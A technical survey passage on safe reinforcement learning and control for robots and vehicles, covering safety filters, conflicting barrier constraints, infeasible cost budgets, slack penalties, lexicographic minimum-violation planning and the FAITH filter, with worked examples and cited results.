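Runs with the rollout-based filter had no violations on either task. The value-based filter allowed some because of errors in the learned value, but fewer than either unfiltered method had. CPO had the most violations on Goal, and unfiltered SAC had the most on Circle.

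On Goal, the filtered policies and unfiltered SAC reached about the same return. CPO was well behind at 100,000 steps and caught up only after much longer training. On Circle, the policy with the rollout-based filter earned a clearly higher return than all the others, including CPO after it converged.

The zero violations match the theorem's prediction for a filter that never accepts an unsafe action. The returns are weaker evidence because the best safe return on these tasks is unknown, so the filtered policies could match other learners and still fall short of it. The rollout-based filter is also stricter than a perfect one, since it rejects any action after which this backup policy fails to stop the car within 100 steps, even if another policy could keep the car safe. Even so, the learner did not fall behind its competitors on these two tasks.

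The comparison also leaves out the work of making the filters. The backup policy trained for 2 million steps, at least 13 times as long as any task policy in the main comparison, and the violation counts cover only the later training. This work matters less if the robot has many tasks to learn, because the designer can reuse the same filter for any task with the same dynamics and constraint. For one short task, it could outweigh the filter's benefit.

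### Faster and slower learning

The theorem concerns only the result of training. During training, a filter can help by keeping the learner out of states where it has nothing useful to learn. Oh et al. observed this on the Circle task, where driving faster earns more reward but makes an unskilled policy hit the wall. The filter blocked those attempts, and training converged in far fewer steps. The effect was smaller on the Goal task because the shortest route to the target often avoids the obstacles anyway.

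Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured a larger effect. Policies trained with the filter and safe starting states reached 80 per cent of their final return in a tenth of the steps that standard training needed, and they passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. The starting states played a large part, since using the filter only to choose them also improved learning considerably.

Each of those steps took about five times as long to compute, because the filter had to solve a planning problem every time. Reaching a return of 200 therefore took roughly twice as much computing time, despite needing fewer steps. Needing fewer steps matters more on a physical robot, where every step takes time and wears the hardware. The filter also adds proportionally less time when the rest of the simulation is slow. In a more detailed simulation that included the drone's onboard software, the filter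 raised the time per step only from 14.4 to 16.4 milliseconds.

A filter can also hide information that the learner needs. If the filter projects to the nearest safe action, then at 22 metres and 20 metres per second it turns any braking below 50 per cent into 50 per cent. Suppose 70 per cent would be best and the policy proposes 20. Changing the proposal to 10 or 30 doesn't change what the car does, so the learner gets no signal that it should brake harder. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

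They compare two ways of training with a projection filter. The learner can treat the filter as part of the environment, as in the theorem, or as the last layer of the policy, so that the training algorithm calculates how each change in the proposal affects the filtered action. They prove that both approaches have the same best return. In the first, aliasing makes the critic's estimate flat across all the unsafe actions that the filter maps to the same safe one, although an imperfect critic's estimate may still slope in a helpful direction. In the second, the calculated effect of changing the proposal in the blocked direction is always exactly zero.

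In tests with deterministic policies, the first approach did clearly better on three of four tasks, and some runs of the second failed to converge. The second also took 3.6 to 12 times as long to compute.

A common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter corrects an action, proportional to the square of the correction's size. This trains the learner to propose actions closer to the safe ones. In theory the penalty is harmless with a perfect filter, because the best safe policy needs no corrections. In practice its effect varied widely. The table gives Markgraf and colleagues' average returns when the filter was part of the environment. Returns closer to zero are better.

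| Task | No penalty | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −45.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −49.8 | −42.8 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.9 |

The large penalty helped the quadrotor, whose safe region surrounds the point where it should hover, so the penalty and the reward both favor staying near that point. In the navigation task, an obstacle always lies between the robot and its goal, and the best route passes close to the obstacle. Random exploration there often produces unsafe proposals, and a large penalty for them can lead the robot to learn a longer route.

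The learning algorithm mattered as much as the task. With a different algorithm, whose policies choose actions at random, a penalty weight of 0.5 improved the average return on the pendulum from −177 to −25. A designer therefore has to tune the penalty for each combination of task and algorithm, without guidance from the theorem.

### Where the guarantee stops

A perfect filter needs the exact feasible region, which is available only for small systems with known dynamics. If a filter is too strict, it confines the learner to a smaller set, and the loss in performance depends on the task, as it did for the car with underestimated brakes. A filter that is too permissive sometimes lets the system leave Ω*, and then the theorem no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to justify training FAITH's task policy through a filter, but they acknowledge that it guarantees nothing for the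 learned filter they deploy.

The second requirement is a safe start. No action is safe outside Ω*, so the filter is undefined there. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues met this requirement by sampling starting states at random and keeping only those from which the filter's planning problem had a solution. They also relaxed the constraints slightly so that the problem would have a solution at every step. This relaxation accounts for the remaining violations, which occurred in 0.2 per cent of training steps.

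The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Its second conclusion applies to algorithms with a convergence proof, and such proofs usually cover small problems or idealised conditions, not the neural networks in these experiments. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) bounds the number of updates its method needs to reach a policy that further updates would barely change, but that policy may not be the best one.

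Finally, the filter has to stay in place after training. The proof shows only that the policy and filter together are optimal. In the filtered process, a policy that proposes coasting at 21 metres is as good as one that proposes full braking, because the car brakes fully either way, but without the filter the first policy crashes. The drone whose return fell from 214 to 31 had learned to rely on corrections in this way.

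### Choosing among controllers that are all safe

A designer can avoid corrections by giving the learner only safe options. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadrotor that has to fly to a point and hover there. At each decision, the learner picks from a fixed list of feedback laws, which are rules that compute the rotor commands from the drone's errors in position, speed and so on. If every law on the list keeps the drone in the same safe set, any sequence of choices is safe, even a random one.

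Tsai and colleagues tested four ways of choosing a drone's control law, each in 40 simulated ten-second flights. None of the 160 flights ended in a safety violation. The trained policy averaged a return of −1,873 and changed laws about 27 times per flight, while random choice averaged −2,353 and changed laws 987 times. In these tests, learning therefore affected how well the drone flew but not whether it stayed safe.

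However, the safety proof does not cover switching between laws. It shows that each law, used on its own, keeps the drone in a safe set, but the shape of that set depends on the law. A policy that switches needs one set that every law preserves, and the proof does not establish that such a set exists. Laws that are stable on their own can become unstable when a controller alternates between them. The flights are encouraging evidence, but not proof, that switching is safe for this drone.

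Even with a complete proof, the approach requires every option to be suitable in every state, which is stricter than controlled invariance, where each state needs only one suitable action. For the car, "always coast" cannot be on the list, even with a kilometre of open road, because a coasting car eventually reaches the obstacle. The designer would have to include a law such as "coast until 21 metres remain, then brake fully" for a car that starts at 20 metres per second. The return is therefore limited to what the listed laws can achieve in combination, which may be well below the best safe return. A perfect filter has no such limit, but the designer of a list needs to find only a few good laws and one set that they all preserve, without computing the whole feasible region.

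## When do several constraints become impossible to meet together?

So far the car has had only one constraint, to stop before the obstacle. Real controllers usually have several, and two of them may require opposite actions. There may be no policy that can meet every constraint from the current state. Or the controller's method may leave it no acceptable action or training update, even though a safe policy exists. Software tends to report all of these cases as "infeasible", so the designer has to find out which one has happened.

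### Two safe regions whose overlap is unsafe

Suppose a robot at position 0 must step to −1 or +1 and then stay there. One constraint forbids +1 and the other forbids −1:

h₁ = x − 0.5 and h₂ = −x − 0.5

From position 0, the robot can meet the constraint on h₁ by stepping to −1 and the constraint on h₂ by stepping to +1. Position 0 is therefore in the feasible region of each constraint, but no step from it meets both.

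We can combine the two constraints into one, max(h₁, h₂), which is positive whenever either is violated. Here it equals |x| − 0.5. Its safety value at position 0 is 0.5, because the robot ends up at −1 or +1 whatever it does. Each constraint on its own has a safety value of −0.5 there.

In general, the peak of max(h₁, h₂) under any one policy is the larger of the two separate peaks. If V is the optimal safety value of the combined constraint, then

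V(s) ≥ max{V₁(s), V₂(s)}

The two sides are equal if one policy is best for both constraints, as full braking is for a car with two obstacles ahead. But V₁ and V₂ may come from different policies, and the system can follow only one. The overlap of two separately computed regions therefore contains every jointly feasible state, but it may also contain states from which a violation is unavoidable.

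This can happen to the braking car if a lorry is following it. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. The lorry is 8 metres behind at the same speed and is already braking at its limit, which is half the car's. The car could stop with 9 metres to spare if the lorry were not there, or drive on and keep the gap at 8 metres or more if the obstacle were not there. But the lorry needs 41 metres to stop, so it will come to rest 3 metres past the face of the obstacle, and the car cannot avoid both the obstacle and the lorry. The larger violation is smallest if the car stops 1.5 metres past the face, where the lorry overruns it by another 1.5 metres. The separate safety values are −9 and −8, and the joint value is 1.5.

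*Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same maximum to describe the states that currently meet every constraint, and notes that this set must also be controlled invariant if a controller is to keep the system inside it. The overlap of the separate regions may also not be controlled invariant, but it is a good starting point for the deletion method. In the robot example, the overlap is only position 0, which the first pass deletes.

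### When barriers leave no action

Many controllers never compute a joint region. They have a barrier function for each constraint and check all the barrier conditions at every step. If the system's rate of change depends linearly on the action, each condition is a linear inequality that rules out all actions on one side of a boundary. The controller then picks the remaining action closest to the proposed one, u_d:

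minimise (u − u_d)² subject to every barrier condition and the motor's limits

Suppose a *quadratic program* chooses the motor input u, which can be anything from −1 to 1. One barrier requires u ≤ −0.5, and another requires u ≥ 0.2. The motor can satisfy either barrier alone, but no value of u satisfies both, so a stronger motor would not help. It would help if the only barrier were u ≥ 1.3, which is beyond the motor's current limit.

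A state can be safe even when the program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an object on a line that can accelerate by at most 2 in either direction and has five limits on its position and velocity. One of them requires position plus velocity to be at least −1. At position 2 and velocity −2.8, the sum is −0.8, which leaves a margin of 0.2. The object's motion lowers the sum by 2.8 per second, but the barrier allows a loss of only 0.2 per second, so the acceleration must be at least 2.6. This exceeds the object's maximum of 2, so the program has no solution. Yet if the object accelerates at 2 for 1.4 seconds, it comes to rest at position 0.04 without breaking any of the five limits.

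The designer can sometimes remove such a conflict by raising the barrier's *gain*, which sets how quickly the margin may shrink. Suppose the condition u ≤ −0.5 comes from

u ≤ −0.7 + γm

with gain γ = 0.2 and margin m = 1. Raising γ to 0.9 changes the condition to u ≤ 0.2, which is compatible with the other barrier's u ≥ 0.2. But if the margin is 0, the condition is u ≤ −0.7 whatever the gain. If the other barrier has no margin left either, no choice of gains will help.

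Mousavi and colleagues turn this into a test for bounded, flat-sided sets. One gain shared by all the barriers can keep the program solvable throughout the set exactly when no corner has a conflict that the gain cannot affect. In their example, they first shrink the set, which excludes the state described above, and then find that any shared gain of at least 7/19 works. The controller keeps the state in this smaller set, so its program always has a solution.

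### Conditions that guarantee an action

For a single state, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, use an exact test. Suppose a robot has two motors with settings u and w, and its barriers require u ≥ 1, w ≥ 1 and u + w ≤ 1. Any two of these conditions are compatible, but all three are not. To see this, write them as

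u − 1 ≥ 0, w − 1 ≥ 0, 1 − u − w ≥ 0

and add them. The settings cancel and leave −1 ≥ 0, which is false. In general, the conditions conflict exactly when some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, cancels the action and leaves a contradiction like this.

With one motor, the constraints can all be met if the largest lower bound on its setting is no greater than the smallest upper bound. Mousavi and colleagues extend this test to several motors by grouping the constraints that depend on the same combination of settings. In their aircraft simulation, the limits on sideslip and sideways load both act through the rudder. A filter that enforced only the roll-rate and sideslip limits let the sideways load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. Enforcing all three limits kept it to 0.00771 g.

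In some systems, the constraints can always be met together, so no test is needed. Cohen and colleagues show this for systems with as many inputs as outputs, where the inputs can steer each output independently and each output has an upper and a lower limit. The only conditions that can oppose each other are the two limits on the same output, and there is always room between them. However, the proof assumes unlimited inputs, which no real motor can provide.

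Constraints that can be met together may also become incompatible when the designer adds a margin for model errors (*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, 2026). The conditions u ≥ 0.2 and u ≤ 0.3 allow a narrow range of actions. Tightening each by 0.1 gives u ≥ 0.3 and u ≤ 0.2, which no action satisfies.

A controller needs an action in every state it may visit, and checking sample states can miss a conflict between them. In an example from Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, the two barriers require

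x ≤ u ≤ (10 − x)/(x − 4)²

At x = 0, u can be anything from 0 to 0.625, and at x = 3, anything from 3 to 7. But at x = 1.5, u must be at least 1.5 and at most 1.36, so no u works. The upper bound is nonlinear in x because the effect of the action depends on the state. For linear systems with linear constraints, checking the corners of a region is enough, because if one action works at one corner and another works at a second, their average works halfway between.

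Another approach is to add a constraint that keeps the system away from states where the optimization program has no solution. Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions*, did this for a car with a target speed of 24 metres per second following another travelling at 13.9. When the gap closes quickly, the barrier constraint can require more braking than the car can produce. Their extra constraint is a speed limit. With barrier gains of 1 and 2, the limit is 19.8 metres per second, so the car can never reach its target speed. Halving both gains raises the limit to 25.7. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it may rule out safe speeds. Xiao and colleagues also warn that, with several safety constraints, the extra conditions may conflict.

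Even a single barrier can require more than a system can deliver if the system starts outside the limit and has a deadline to return. Suppose an object is 1 metre outside and has 5 seconds. A constant speed of 0.2 metres per second is enough. The barrier in Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Finite-time Convergent Control Barrier Functions with Feasibility Guarantees*, instead requires a speed proportional to the object's distance from a target point inside the limit. If that point is 1 metre inside, the required speed starts at 0.28 metres per second, too fast for a motor that can reach only 0.25. Moving the point to 10 metres inside lowers the starting speed to 0.21. The paper proves that no conflict can occur if the most the barrier could require on the way back is within what the motor can always deliver.

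### Budgets that no policy can meet

A constrained Markov decision process can set a separate limit on each kind of cost. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a crowded street, which adds 1 unit of collision risk, and a steep one, which adds 1 unit of motor wear. It may average at most 0.4 units of each per trip. The robot could meet either limit alone by always avoiding the street that adds that cost. If it takes the crowded street with probability p, its average risk is p and its average wear is 1 − p. These always add up to 1, but the limits add up to only 0.8, so no policy can meet both.

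A method with Lagrange multipliers will never converge on this task. Each update changes each multiplier by the learning rate times the amount by which the corresponding cost exceeds its budget. The two excesses add up to 0.2 under every policy. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sum of the multipliers therefore grows by at least 0.002 per update and is at least 20 after 10,000 updates.

The task would be possible if the robot could stay in the depot without penalty, but it would have to stay there on at least a fifth of its trips.

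### Updates with no acceptable step

A learner's update can also have no solution even when some policy meets all the constraints. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts the effect of each update from data collected with the current policy. These predictions are reliable only for similar policies, so CPO searches within a *trust region* around the current one. Suppose the current policy has an average cost of 40, the limit is 25, and no policy in the trust region has a predicted cost below 36. The update then has no solution, even if a very different policy would have an average cost of 10.

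CPO handles this case with a recovery step that ignores the reward and lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows. If each recovery step lowers the cost by 4, the policy is within the limit after four steps, and CPO goes back to improving the return.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of update in both cases. Their method, FCPO, lets a policy exceed its budgets at a price σ per unit and minimises

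−return + σ × total excess over the budgets

within the trust region. Every update now has a solution. If σ is large enough and the original problem has a solution, the two problems have the same one. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the excess never increases, and once the policy is within its budgets the return never falls. The version used in the experiments relies on approximations that the proof does not cover.

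On the delivery task, the total excess is 0.2 for every p between 0.4 and 0.6 and larger outside that range. With a large σ, FCPO would converge to the policy in that range with the highest reward, but the excess would remain at 0.2 however large σ was.

Sun and colleagues compared five methods on eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. FCPO met the limit on six. The table shows the average reward on four tasks, with the average cost in brackets. FOCOPS is similar to CPO but needs less computation, CPPOPID adjusts its multipliers with a feedback controller, and P3O uses a penalty without FCPO's trust region.

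| Method | PointCircle | Swimmer | CarGoal | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.0 (15.0) | 39.5 (26.7) | 22.5 (30.3) | 20.0 (26.5) |
| FOCOPS | 64.2 (84.1) | 44.6 (25.2) | 19.8 (30.8) | 16.7 (29.3) |
| CPPOPID | 86.6 (46.9) | 41.3 (23.2) | 12.2 (24.6) | 9.4 (28.6) |
| P3O | 56.1 (1.0) | 21.1 (42.9) | −0.1 (15.7) | 0.8 (27.9) |
| FCPO | 96.2 (13.7) | 147.4 (19.4) | 24.0 (31.4) | 21.3 (29.8) |

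FCPO earned the highest reward on all four tasks, but it also had the highest cost on the two Goal tasks. Costs varied widely between runs, so small differences around the limit mean little.

### When return and risk pull in opposite directions

An update can also fail because the change that raises the return fastest increases the risk. Suppose a policy has two parameters. The return rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and the risk falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Adding the two directions gives (0, 1), which lowers the risk but does not raise the return.

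*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* introduces CCPO, which removes from the return and risk directions the part of each that opposes the other. The return direction becomes (0.5, 0.5), which leaves the risk unchanged to a first approximation, and the risk direction becomes (0, 1), which leaves the return unchanged. CCPO then takes a weighted sum of the two, here about (0.29, 0.71), which improves both return and risk. If the original directions are almost exactly opposite, very little of either is left, so CCPO follows the risk direction alone, much like CPO's recovery step.

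CCPO merges all the constraints into one risk signal, using a softened version of the maximum. With exact gradients and a small enough step, each combined update provably raises the return and lowers this risk. Under a further assumption, the policy gets close to the lowest achievable risk after a finite number of updates. That lowest risk need not be zero, and it cannot be zero if two constraints are incompatible. Because the constraints are merged, CCPO resolves conflicts between return and risk but not between one constraint and another.

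CCPO had the lowest violation rate of the constrained methods on three of four simulated navigation tasks, and was close to the lowest on the fourth. On CarGoal, it violated the constraints in 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for CPO, and had a higher return, at 28.6 against 12.7. On RacecarGoal, its violation rate was 4.5 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for CPO, but its return was lower, at 13.9 against 17.7.

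### An impossible task or a badly trained policy?

Sun and colleagues' results show how easily a training failure can be mistaken for an impossible constraint. They trained FCPO on CarGoal with four values of σ between 5 and 40, and its cost stayed between 29.3 and 29.9, above the limit of 25. The limit was attainable, because CPPOPID and P3O both met it on the same task, although P3O earned almost no reward. No method met the limit on PointGoal, so the results leave open whether it was attainable there. Poor training is the likelier explanation, because a robot that stayed where it started would probably incur little cost.

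When a policy violates some of its constraints, a designer can check whether they can all be met together by training a second policy for safety alone. If the second policy meets every constraint, the problem lies with the original policy. If it fails, the designer can train a separate policy for each constraint. If each of these meets its own constraint, that suggests that the constraints conflict but doesn't prove it.

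As with a single state, a proof that the constraints cannot all be met has to rule out every policy. For the delivery robot, the two costs always add up to more than the two budgets. More generally, if some weighted sum of the costs is always larger than the same weighted sum of the budgets, no policy can meet them all. However, the lowest cost found when training a policy may not be the lowest possible.

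The braking car is easier because full braking is known to be the safest policy. In the CCPO experiments, the boundary of the feasible region was found by simulating full braking from a grid of states. CCPO and CPO stopped safely from all 15 test states, with average costs 1 and 39 per cent above the optimum, respectively. Three other methods failed from at least one of those states even though a safe stop was possible, so their failures came from training. Simulating full braking would not find the boundary if a lorry were close behind, because braking harder would not help meet both constraints.

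## What should a controller do when a violation cannot be avoided?

A controller still has to act when no policy can meet the constraint from its current state. It should take the least bad action, but "least bad" can be defined in several ways, and the choice of action can depend on the definition.

Suppose a controller in such a state has three options. Option A violates the constraint by 0.2 for the next 50 steps. Option B violates it by 1, but only in the next step. Option C meets the constraint for 40 steps and then violates it by 3 for 5 steps.

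| Option | Peak violation | Steps in violation | First violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 50 | step 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | step 1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | step 41 |

A has the smallest peak, B has the fewest steps in violation, and C delays the violation longest. The learning methods described earlier would therefore make different choices. RCRL minimises the peak, so it would choose A. Feasible policy iteration with the constraint decay function would choose C, because that function depends only on the delay.

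The cost value function adds up discounted violations, so which option has the lowest total depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 39 for A, 1 for B and 3.2 for C, so B is lowest. With γ = 0.9, they are 9, 0.9 and 0.05, so C is lowest. A designer who lowers γ to make training more stable may therefore also change which accident the controller causes.

The choice of measure can affect the best policy only outside the feasible region, because inside it a safe policy has no violation to measure. Outside, the choice is a value judgement about what a violation does. If a vessel bursts above a certain pressure, the peak matters most. If workers are breathing fumes, the length of exposure matters too. Option C delays the accident but makes it larger, so the delay is valuable only if someone could step in during those 40 steps or the prediction might be wrong.

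A designer can also combine measures. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) considers a car that must leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two paths stray equally far from the lane, so they tie on peak violation, but only one returns to the lane afterwards. The paper's score adds the size of a violation to w times the fraction of the plan for which it has lasted. For a 50-step plan, option A scores 0.2 + 0.98w and option B scores 1, so A is better when w is below about 0.82. Option C is never best, because the score ignores when a violation begins.

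### Slack variables

The most common remedy in model predictive control is to let the planner break a constraint at a price. Suppose the planner minimises f₀(x) subject to constraints fᵢ(x) ≤ 0. *Slack variables* sᵢ measure how far it exceeds each limit:

minimise f₀(x) + κ(s₁ + s₂ + …) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0

The problem with soft constraints has a solution even when the original one does not. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) uses soft constraints because disturbances, or a linear model of a nonlinear plant, can otherwise leave the controller with no input to apply. *Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) softens most of its constraints but keeps the limits on the next input hard, because the actuators cannot physically exceed them.

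As with the penalty weight σ in FCPO, if κ is large enough, the planner breaks a constraint only when it has to. Suppose a motor setting u should be as close as possible to 2 but must not exceed 1, and the planner minimises (u − 2)² + κs with u ≤ 1 + s and slack s ≥ 0. With κ = 1, the best setting is 1.5, which breaks the limit even though the motor could meet it. With κ = 2 or more, the best setting is 1. A penalty on s² instead of s would always leave some violation, because a small enough s reduces (u − 2)² by more than it adds to the penalty.

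The threshold for κ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, which changes with the situation. If the target were 10 instead of 2, κ would have to be at least 18. *A recursively feasible and convergent Sequential Convex Programming procedure* (2018) notes that designers rarely know the multipliers in advance and therefore tend to use large penalties. But *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large penalty is harmful. In non-convex problems, the 2018 procedure may also converge to a plan that still violates a constraint.

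When every option violates a constraint, the form of the penalty determines which option the planner chooses. With a separate slack variable for each step, the violations total 10 for A, 1 for B and 15 for C, so a large κ favours B. If all the steps share one slack variable, the penalty depends on the peak violation and favours A. A planner with a horizon of only 20 steps would choose C, because C has no violation within those steps.

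### Ranking the constraints

If some constraints matter more than others, the designer can rank them. The better of two plans is then the one with the smaller violation of the highest-ranked constraint on which they differ. This is a *lexicographic* order, like the order of words in a dictionary.

The ranking would settle the delivery robot problem from the previous section, where average collision risk and motor wear add up to 1 but neither may exceed 0.4. If risk ranks first, the robot takes the crowded street on 40 per cent of its trips, which meets the risk limit but exceeds the wear limit by 0.2. If wear ranks first, it takes that street on 60 per cent of its trips.

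Vada, Slupphaug and colleagues (2001) report in *Linear MPC with Optimal Prioritized Infeasibility Handling* that some commercial controllers dropped their lowest-ranked constraints when the planning problem had no solution. Once a constraint is dropped, nothing limits how badly the plan violates it. Vada and colleagues instead relax each constraint as little as its rank allows. In their simulation of a refinery column that separates gasoline from diesel, gasoline has priority because they assume it is worth more.

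Penalties alone rarely reproduce a strict ranking of constraints. With weights of 100 and 1, exceeding the more important limit by 0.01 incurs a smaller penalty than exceeding the other by 5, so the planner would violate the more important constraint. For linear systems, Vada and colleagues compute weights in advance that give the correct ranking in every state the method covers. They doubt that a designer could find such weights by hand.

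They also give each constraint a higher priority at later time steps than at earlier ones. They prove that all violations then end after a finite time if the model is exact and the state stays within a bounded region. This ranking is the opposite of choosing the longest delay, and it favours option B, the only one whose violation is over after one step.

In robotics, this approach is called *minimum-violation planning*. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) applies it to a car that has to reach a destination. The car's first priority is to stay off the sidewalk, its second is to avoid crossing solid lines, and its third is to avoid driving in the wrong direction or crossing dotted lines. Within each priority level, the planner adds up weighted violations, which it mostly measures by duration. *Formal Methods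 for Autonomous Systems* (2023) likewise ranks groups of rules and weights the rules within each group.

The weights within a rank can change the route. In one simulation, two obstacles blocked the right lane. With no penalty for crossing the dotted line, the car returned to its lane between them. With a penalty of 10 per crossing, it stayed in the wrong lane until it had passed both, because that route had the lower score (84.1, against 87.4 for returning between them). Reyes Castro and colleagues also tested the planner on a golf cart, which overtook a stalled car on a university campus.

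In this method, reaching the destination outranks every rule, so the car will drive on the sidewalk if there is no other way through. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) instead treats progress as a rule that can be relaxed. When no trajectory satisfies every rule, it relaxes the lowest-ranked ones first. In one scenario, letting the car drive below the minimum speed was enough.

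A strict ranking can also give absurd results. Vada and colleagues point out that violations of 0.10, 0.01 and 10,000 rank ahead of 0.10, 0.011 and 0, because a difference of 0.001 in the second constraint outweighs any difference in the third. Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting violations into a few levels. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 kilometre per hour might be the same level, and 10 a higher one. In their overtaking example, collisions have levels 0 and 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and leaving the lane 0 to 3. The planner can then pack the ranking into a single number:

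32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + lane violation

A path with levels 0, 1 and 1 scores 5, while one that stays in its lane but makes little progress, with levels 0, 5 and 0, scores 20. An ordinary solver can minimise this score. But two almost equal violations can fall into different levels, and that difference then overrides everything ranked lower.

Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated checker approve each of these manoeuvres, because the vehicle is deliberately breaking a rule. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

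### Learning how far to relax a limit

A third approach is to let the learner choose new limits during training. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, developed it for supervised learning, and Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to policies. In terms of costs and budgets, the learner solves

maximise return − price(x) subject to costᵢ ≤ budgetᵢ + xᵢ

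where xᵢ is the amount by which it relaxes budget i. The designer chooses the price function. (Ding and colleagues write it as h, but it is unrelated to the constraint function.) The learner relaxes each budget until the return from relaxing it slightly more would no longer cover the extra price.

Suppose the delivery robot earns the same reward on both streets, and let x₁ and x₂ be the amounts by which it exceeds its risk and wear budgets. If the penalty is x₁² + x₂², the robot exceeds each budget by 0.1 and divides its trips equally between the streets. If the penalty is 9x₁² + x₂², which penalizes extra collision risk more heavily, it exceeds the risk budget by 0.02 and the wear budget by 0.18.

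Ding and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to spend a minimum time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third. The robot could not meet both minimums. A method with fixed limits learned a policy that did not monitor the third area, whereas the new method balanced all three and earned more reward.

The weakness is that the learner may also relax a limit it could have met. Suppose relaxing a limit by x adds x to the return and incurs a penalty of αx². The best relaxation is then 1/(2α), which is 0.5 with α = 1 and 0.05 with α = 10. It is never zero, even if the original limit was attainable, because the penalty for a small enough relaxation is less than the gain in return. Ding and colleagues used squared penalties like this in their experiments. A designer who wants the learner to keep attainable limits needs a penalty that rises steeply from the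 start, as the linear slack penalty does. The relaxed limits also apply only to averages, like any limit in a constrained Markov decision process.

### One filter for feasible and infeasible states

Slack and ranking methods usually need a model of the system and solve an optimisation problem at every step. FAITH, which Zhang and colleagues developed, uses a trained neural network instead. When it cannot prevent a violation, it minimises the peak violation, without first having to determine whether the state is feasible.

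FAITH begins with a safety critic and a backup actor, trained on the discounted safety equation described earlier. Let Q(s, a) be the critic's estimate of the safety Q-function. A task policy proposes an action a₀, and a third network, the *feedforward filter*, adds a correction to produce the action a that the robot carries out. During training, the filter minimises

‖a − a₀‖² + λ max{Q(s, a) + δ, 0}

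The first term is the squared size of the correction. The second penalizes actions that the critic rates as unsafe, with a safety margin δ. Zhang and colleagues raise λ during training until it reaches a large maximum.

In the braking car example, one formula covers both cases. Let b be the braking force as a fraction of full braking, and suppose the task policy proposes coasting and δ = 0. At 22 metres and 20 metres per second, Q = 1 − 2b, so any b of at least 0.5 is safe. The filter's best choice is the smaller of λ and 0.5, so when λ ≥ 0.5 it applies the least braking that is safe.

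At 15 metres, Q = 8 − 2b is positive for every b, so the penalty always applies and the best choice is b = λ, up to a limit of 1. With λ = 0.5, the car brakes at half strength and will overshoot by 7 metres even if it brakes fully afterwards. With λ ≥ 1, it brakes fully at once and overshoots by 6 metres, the minimum. A penalty large enough to keep feasible states safe may therefore be too small to minimise harm in infeasible ones.

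Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this excess harm. Let a* be the action with the lowest Q. When no action satisfies the critic's safety condition, the filter's best action a has a loss no higher than that of a*, so

λ[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*)] ≤ ‖a* − a₀‖² − ‖a − a₀‖² ≤ diam(A)²

where diam(A) is the largest distance between any two allowed actions. Dividing by λ gives

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*) ≤ diam(A)²/λ

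For the car with λ = 0.5, the bound is 2 metres and the actual excess is 1 metre. The bound applies only to predicted harm, so the chosen action may still differ greatly from a* if the two have similar values of Q. The bound also becomes looser as the number of action variables grows. For a robot with 29 joint commands, each between −1 and 1, diam(A)² is 116, so guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 requires λ of at least 11,600. The bound also assumes that the filter minimises its loss exactly for every input, which a trained network does only approximately.

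As in the theorem of Oh and colleagues, the task policy trains through the filter on the task reward, without a safety penalty. The backup actor takes control during some training runs so that the critic is also trained on the results of the backup actor's actions. After training, the robot needs only the task policy and the filter.

### Results on two small systems

The first test was a double integrator with acceleration between −1 and 1. Its position had to stay between −1 and 1, but the reward was highest at −2 and 2. Of 4,096 starting states, 350 were infeasible. Zhang and colleagues trained each method three times and tested the safest of three late versions from each run.

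FAITH had no violations from feasible starts and the highest return of the methods that were safe there. From infeasible starts, it braked immediately, and its average peak violation was 0.1499, the same as the optimal controller's. A policy trained with a violation penalty of 100 in its reward also reached this minimum, so a filter is not needed to achieve this result alone.

In the second test, the Car-Circle task from Safety Gym, every start was feasible. FAITH had no violations, while all the baselines had some. The next table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues changed parts of the method. Lower is better in the fourth column.

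| Version | Double integrator return | Safe runs | Peak violation | Car-Circle return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% | 0.150 | 19.2 | 100% |
| Quarter of the maximum λ | −208.2 | 0.01% | 0.331 | 19.0 | 95.3% |
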